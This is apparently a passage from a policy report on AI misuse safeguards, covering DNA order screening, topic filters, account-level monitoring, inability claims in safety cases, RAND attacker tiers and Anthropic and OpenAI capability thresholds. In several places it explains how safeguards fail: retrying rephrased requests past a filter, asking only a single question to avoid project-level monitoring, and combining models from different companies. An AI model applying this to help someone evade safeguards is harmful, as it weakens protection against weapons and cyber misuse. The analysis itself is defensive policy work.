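A government can also license new technology without assessing whether it weakens a control. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator licensed a plant to enrich uranium with lasers. Acton recounts that the regulator thought assessing the effect on the spread of weapons was a job for the rest of the government, which ignored it. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge came from the company that wanted the licence. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

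AI companies publish far longer assessments of their own models, and institutes such as UK AISI test some of them independently. But models change much faster than centrifuges did. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in three runs out of ten, and within about a month a later version finished it in six. A list of dangerous capabilities that took years to agree on would be out of date before anyone applied it. The NSG's catch-all rule suits AI better because it allows refusals based on what someone seems to intend, even for items that aren't on any list.

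The burglar alarm is also less useful when misuse happens quickly. In North Korea's case, there were twelve years to act. The credential-stealing campaign that Google described took less than six hours, so a review the next day would have come too late.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is the safeguard in biology most like a trigger list. Suppliers check what was ordered and who ordered it, at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object. They don't need to know whether the customer used an AI model, or which one, so open models don't weaken this check as directly as they weaken a developer's own filters.

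Screening can also stop a project that a model has helped up to that point, because every necessary step has to succeed. This may partly explain why experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to lower the risk so much. But the survey combined mandatory screening with protection against jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much each would contribute.

DNA suppliers face the same problem as the 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If only some screen orders carefully, a customer can look for one that doesn't, which is the argument for legally requiring all of them to screen. Suppliers also need to keep their checks up to date, since every model that SecureBio tested beat the median expert on the ABC-Bench task relevant to screening. Screening covers only projects that depend on ordered DNA, and it doesn't protect any other step.

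### Filters on chosen topics

AI developers also block answers on selected weapons topics, and the effect depends on which steps the filter covers. In the worked example, Model A raised the skilled attacker's chance of success from 0.11% to 15.5% by helping at two bottlenecks. A filter that blocked this help at both bottlenecks would remove the whole gain, while one that blocked it at a single bottleneck would leave his chance at 1.3%. A filter on the eight ordinary steps would not change his chance.

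Model B gave the less skilled attacker a 170-fold gain, all of it from the eight ordinary steps, so a filter on the two bottlenecks wouldn't reduce his gain. There is little need to reduce it, because he still finished only 0.17% of the time. Leaving ordinary help unfiltered is reasonable as long as the bottlenecks remain. If a different model or new equipment removed them, the same help would become far more dangerous.

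Choosing which topics to block is hard because the missing step may look harmless. A filter that blocked questions about art forgery would miss a request for letters in period French. A filter that blocked those letters would annoy novelists and historians but would not stop the retired archivist, who can write her own. In biology, many novices would need help growing cells or working out why an experiment failed, and students ask about the same things. GPT-6 Astra still answered most of OpenAI's 60 troubleshooting questions, perhaps because ordinary biologists need the same advice.

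A filter also adds a step that the attacker can retry. Suppose it blocks 90% of his requests. If he can rephrase a request twenty times, he has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. If each blocked request carries a 20% chance that the company closes his account, and he can't open another, his chance falls to about 36%. Bans help more in this example than raising the block rate to 95%, which would still leave him a 64% chance without bans.

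### Watching the whole project

A developer could also review all of an account's activity over weeks instead of judging one request at a time, because requests that each seem ordinary may together form a recognisable project. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts did this after the fact, matching each account's activity to the stages of an attack. This approach also depends less on knowing the bottleneck in advance, because the requests may show what the user can't do.

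Recognising misuse from a series of requests works worst against an attacker who lacks only one step. He does everything else without the model and asks a single question, so there is no series to recognise. A forger, for example, might ask for some letters in French and never mention the painting. Someone who gives a model the whole project leaves a much fuller record, but he is usually the less capable attacker, unless the model can finish the project alone.

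Companies also cannot monitor an attacker who runs an open model on his own machine. The only remaining safeguards are outside the model, such as DNA screening, banks that question payments, and auction houses that test a painting's pigments.

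## Inability claims limited to one step and one type of attacker

A developer makes an inability claim when it argues that its model could not enable a given harm even with no safeguards in place. If the claim is true, the developer doesn't need to filter or monitor for that harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this the simplest and best understood safety argument, and describes developers at the time as largely relying on it, openly or not. The alternatives are control arguments, in which safeguards stop a capable model from causing the harm, and trustworthiness arguments, in which a capable model reliably behaves well.

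### The parts of a safety case

Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before anyone wrote them for AI. The template by Goemans and colleagues, who include staff of the UK institute now called AISI, covers cyberattacks and has four kinds of component:

- **Claims** are statements that can be true or false, such as "this model is no better than an apprentice at finding software flaws".
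- **Arguments** connect a claim to smaller claims that support it. An argument may split the claim into parts, such as one for each type of attack. It may also replace something testers can't measure, such as skill against real systems, with something they can, such as a score on practice puzzles.
- **Evidence** supports the smallest claims. It includes test results, experiments with people, expert opinion and outside reviews.
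- **Defeaters** are reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly.

The top claim in the template is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this claim into one about familiar attacks and one about new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for an attack they haven't thought of, so for new kinds they rely on monitoring after release, with a plan to revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary. For familiar attacks they list risk models, each naming an actor, a harm and a target.

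In the main example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with no security training, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person tries to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. Testers check whether the model raises the non-expert to the next tier, an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience. They use one set of puzzles for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, and set the thresholds by how well people in each tier do with only an internet search. If the non-expert can't reach the apprentice's score with the model's help, the inability claim holds for that risk model.

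The test results support an inability claim only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, a process called elicitation. This can include better prompts, extra tools, software that lets the model act as an agent, and further training on examples. Goemans and colleagues would match the effort to the attacker, so a claim about beginners needs less elicitation than a claim about states. A claim about states could still be wrong because a state may have a private collection of software flaws and train the model on it, which the testers can't do. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level leaves some room for this.

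Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later work should give each one a probability. A safety case would then resemble the chain of steps it describes. If it depended on six independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, it would have only a 53% chance of being sound.

In their template, Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that can't enable those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Model A in the worked example is a counterexample, because it left the less skilled attacker almost certain to fail but greatly helped the skilled one. Across the nine risk models in SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more, so these results don't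 support testing only beginners either. An inability claim about beginners therefore needs a separate claim about skilled attackers.

Goemans and colleagues also define uplift as a rise to a higher tier, so an attacker who does the same thing far more often gets no uplift. A hypothetical criminal whose agent framework took him from 5 successes a year to 100 would stay in the same tier. They acknowledge this gap. SaferAI's researchers separate three kinds of uplift: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to reach larger or better defended victims. A developer could correctly claim that a model doesn't provide one kind of uplift even if it provides the others.

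### RAND's five tiers

Many descriptions of cyber attackers borrow from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind them.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
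| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the strongest states |

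The concrete numbers are the most useful part of RAND's attacker tiers, because two people who disagree about what makes an attacker "sophisticated" can still agree on what ten professionals with $1 million means. RAND describes the tiers as points on a continuum, and each tier includes the abilities of those below it.

A single scale can't show which steps an attacker can't do. RAND's OC3 category contains both criminal groups and insiders. Insiders have much less money and skill but already have access to the organisation. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same. An inability claim needs a separate profile for each, since getting in may be a bottleneck for criminal groups but isn't one for insiders.

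The gaps between tiers are also wide. An OC3 attacker has ten times as many people as an OC2 attacker and a hundred times the budget. A model could make a lone hacker several times as likely to succeed without making him as capable as a criminal syndicate, so a test that looks only for a full tier of uplift would miss a large gain.

The same tier label can describe different attackers. Goemans and colleagues treat a novice with no technical skill and several weeks to spend as equivalent to OC1, but RAND's OC1 operator has some professional expertise and several days. A developer should therefore describe the attacker's profile as well as cite the label.

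### Rewriting a broad claim

"The model cannot carry out a cyberattack" is too broad to test. Nobody could run every attack, and a model that fails at all of them might still supply the one step a particular attacker lacks. Here is a narrower version with invented values:

"The attacker would be a lone professional hacker at RAND's second tier who already has an employee's login on a company network, and every tool and open model that was public on 1 July 2026. Giving him this model without its safeguards, along with the best published agent software and $10,000 of computing, would raise his chance of gaining administrator privileges within four weeks by a factor of at most 1.5."

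| Part of the claim | Evidence that supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor profile: a lone professional with $10,000 | Tests with people of similar skill | Real attackers at this tier are better, or work in groups |
| Step: from an employee's login to an administrator's powers | Tests that start from such a login on a realistic network | The attacker has a route that the test network lacked |
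| Baseline tools: everything public on 1 July 2026 | A control group with the same tools | The control group had worse tools than attackers use |
| Time allowed: four weeks | Trials of that length | Success was still rising when the trial ended |
| Elicitation effort: best published software, $10,000 of computing | Records showing that further effort stopped helping, and an outside review | Someone gets a much higher score from the same model |
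| Margin of uplift: 1.5 times | Enough runs or participants to rule out a larger gain | The plausible range extends above 1.5 |

The margin determines how much testing the developer needs. Suppose the hacker has a 5% chance at this step without the model, and the claim allows him up to 7.5% with it. If testers let the model try the step alone, they would need 48 runs without a success to be confident that its true success rate is below 7.5%.

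A test of the model alone would cover only a hacker who hands it the whole step. A hacker and a model working together might do better than either alone, as the agents in the Canadian study did when an expert gave them a plan. To measure the joint gain, the developer would need a human uplift trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%, the trial would need about 1,470 people in each group, while the Cambridge laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take only about 50 in each group. A developer who runs an affordable trial can therefore rule out a large gain but not a small one, and should set the margin accordingly.

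Karnofsky suggests evidence that is easier to gather. He would first describe the hardest test that is practical to run, which he calls a limit eval, such as guiding an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Testers could then design easier tests of skills that the limit eval requires, and a model that fails one probably lacks the dangerous capability.

Testers can infer from a failed prerequisite that a model won't enable an attack only if the attacker lacks that skill too. A model that can't paint would fail a prerequisite for producing a fake painting, but the forger paints well and needs only the letters. For a claim about one type of attacker, testers should choose prerequisites from that attacker's bottlenecks.

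Claude Mythos Preview's success on AISI's simulated network suggests that the example claim would be false for the strongest models of 2026, at least where there are no defenders.

### No uplift anywhere, or one step out of reach

A developer can support an inability claim about a whole project in two ways. The no-uplift strategy is to show that the model gives no material uplift at any of the attacker's bottlenecks. The blocked-step strategy is to show that one necessary step stays out of the attacker's reach by every known route, even with the model's help.

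For the skilled attacker in the product model, a developer using the no-uplift strategy needs to test only the two bottleneck steps. If the AI doesn't improve his chances at those steps, perfect help with the other eight raises his overall chance of success only from 0.11% to 0.25%, unless the time he saves improves his own work at the bottlenecks.

Small gains at each bottleneck can produce a large gain for the whole project because they multiply. A 1.5-fold gain at each of two bottlenecks gives a 2.25-fold gain overall, and the same gain at each of five gives 7.6-fold. To keep the overall gain below twofold with five bottlenecks, the developer would have to rule out gains above 1.15-fold at each. The number of tests also grows with the number of attacker types. Five types with three bottlenecks each could need fifteen sets of tests.

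The blocked-step strategy needs much less work. If an attacker has only a one in 1,000 chance of completing a necessary step even with the model's help, their chance of finishing can't be higher than that, so the developer can admit that the model is excellent at everything else. One test can also cover several kinds of attacker if none of them can do the step. This is the usual argument that AI adds little biological risk.

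The argument works only if the blocked step is very hard. If the skilled attacker's chance of completing that step stays at 5%, a model that is perfect at every other step could still raise his overall chance of success from 0.11% to 5%, a 46-fold gain. Retries would weaken the block further.

The "every known route" condition is also hard to meet. If a step has six independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can try them all gets through 11% of the time. Getting into a computer network is a poor candidate for a blocked step. In a later report on protecting AI companies' research ideas, RAND lists 44 ways an attacker might get at them, and its experts thought that even OC1 attackers could use several, including exposed passwords and configuration mistakes. Those succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Getting fissile material is a better candidate because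 a weapons programme has only a few ways to do it.

A blocked-step claim can also become false while the model stays the same. Suppose a would-be forger has old canvases but can neither paint nor write period French. A developer might argue that a model that writes perfect letters in period French is harmless in his hands, because he has no painting to sell. That would stop being true if he hired a painter, or if he got access to a new kind of printer that imitates brushwork or another company's painting robot.

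The change can be large. Suppose the skilled attacker has a one in 1,000 chance at one bottleneck, and Model A helps him only at the other. His chance of finishing is 0.026% with the model and 0.002% without it, which almost anyone would call safe. If he hires a specialist who raises his chance at the first bottleneck to 60%, his chance of finishing becomes 15.5% with the model and 1.3% without it. The model's contribution rises from a few hundredths of a percentage point to 14 points.

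A no-uplift claim would still hold if the specialist joined the attacker, because a model that gives no material help at any bottleneck still gives none when someone else supplies a step. The claim could fail if defenders harden a step that used to be easy, since that step then becomes a bottleneck that nobody tested the model on.

Developers who rely on a blocked step should still test the model at the other bottlenecks, to learn how much danger there would be if that step were no longer blocked and how quickly they would have to act.

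### What the companies' thresholds specify

Anthropic and OpenAI both define capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. The table summarizes Anthropic's July wording and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

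| Threshold | Actor | Step or task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a known weapon, and using it | None stated |
| CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Work on a new weapon that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
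| High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or no person at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a known or new one without human help | None stated |
| High, cyber | None named | Removing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale | Existing bottlenecks |
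| Critical, cyber | None named | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | None stated |

Most of these levels specify an actor and a whole project. CB-2 comes closest to naming a bottleneck, because Anthropic identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to new weapons and asks whether the model can substitute for it. OpenAI's High level for cyber explicitly mentions bottlenecks but doesn't specify which attackers face them. None of the six levels gives a numerical margin. They use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" instead.

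Karnofsky quotes an earlier OpenAI threshold that a model could reach by enabling either an expert to develop a new threat or someone with basic training to create any threat. Separating the two actors was an improvement, because they need help with different steps and a single test could not have covered both.

If the baseline moves to include each new public model, an inability claim gets easier to make as attackers become better equipped. A fixed baseline, such as the best AI of 2023, avoids this problem.

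Anthropic tries to limit the use of the moving baseline. It promises to publish an analysis of competing models if it decides that the absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

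Companies can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the old wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is easier to test because it specifies the missing skill. However, a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

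This case arose soon afterward, in June, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than those for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether the old wording would have changed the judgment.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover the two kinds of weapon, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic tests its models' cyber skills and restricts some of them, but it has published no clear cutoff for those skills.

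### Where developers no longer claim inability

In 2025, Anthropic stopped claiming that its strongest models could not give dangerous help with known chemical and biological weapons. It could not rule out such help from Claude Opus 4 and released the model with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it judged Claude Opus 5.5 the same way.

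Once a model is at CB-1, the safety argument depends on controls, and a low score on a biology test no longer helps. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stolen weights. The developer has to show that users can't reliably get around the filters, that it notices those who try, and that thieves can't easily take the weights.

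Anthropic still claims inability for new weapons, but with a smaller margin. The claim now depends on the model falling short as a substitute for a handful of specialists. That is hard to test because there are few such specialists to compare the model with, and they are unlikely to have months free for a trial.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic considers the uplift limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise. Separating the two groups is right because they have different bottlenecks. Trials on novices can't show how much the model speeds up experts, so that question remains open.

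In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't go beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remain low "given our current mitigations". Comparing the two models reduces the testing needed, but any mistake in the assessment of the older model carries over to the newer one. The comparison also covers capabilities and not risks, which depend on who can use each model and which safeguards it has. A model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at one bottleneck.

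OpenAI can hardly claim that GPT-6 Astra is unable to troubleshoot, since the model beat or roughly matched the experts on three of the four tests. Much of the protection therefore depends on the model's refusals and on OpenAI limiting the more permissive GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved laboratories.

With their safeguards switched off, the strongest models have completed whole simulated cyberattacks. The remaining inability claims in computer security are about harder conditions, such as a network monitored by a capable security team. Nobody has published a test under such conditions that a developer could cite.

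A developer who moves to a control argument still needs to know the bottlenecks, because they determine which steps the filters must cover. The narrow inability claim can help by identifying steps where the model is still useless and the filters can be less strict.

### When a claim expires

The narrow claim should include a date because every part of it can go out of date. RAND warns that its own ratings of attack feasibility describe the present and that some may change substantially. Three kinds of change should prompt a developer to review the claim.

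Better agent software can raise a model's score without any change to the model. An inability claim based on tests with the best software available in July may therefore be false by December. Any elicitation effort that finished in the spring would not have included the agent frameworks that criminals adopted in 2026.

An attacker blocked at one step may get past it with another company's model. Suppose one model raises the skilled attacker's chance from 0.05 to 0.6 at his first bottleneck only, and a second model does the same at his other bottleneck only. Each company could truthfully report that its model raises his overall chance of success only to 1.3%, but using both models would raise it to 15.5%. At least one espionage group already uses several companies' models. A developer should therefore test its model in combination with the best public models, as well as comparing it with them.

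An inability claim can become outdated when the bottleneck moves. Suppose a developer had based a claim on the Cambridge trial, where novices got stuck on DNA assembly. Newer models are better at designing the pieces, so the developer would now need a new trial, even if no later trial had yet shown novices succeeding. Kemp's account of the centrifuge describes the same change happening more slowly.

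Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or when a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Only changes in Anthropic's own models trigger these extra analyses. If another company released an open model that supplied a missing step, or laboratory robots became much cheaper, Anthropic might not report on the change for up to six months. The policy would be stronger with a trigger for outside events.

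Goemans and colleagues account for outside events by wanting developers to monitor the threat and revise the safety case as the threat changes. They list two defeaters for this plan: harm may come faster than the developer can notice and respond, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. An outside body that could declare a claim expired would help with the second problem but not the first.

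When a claim about an open model no longer holds, the developer can't withdraw the model or add filters that users can't remove, so Goemans and colleagues want safety cases for open models to look further ahead. The blocked-step strategy is a particularly poor choice for these models, because it works only if no other source supplies the step for as long as people keep the files.
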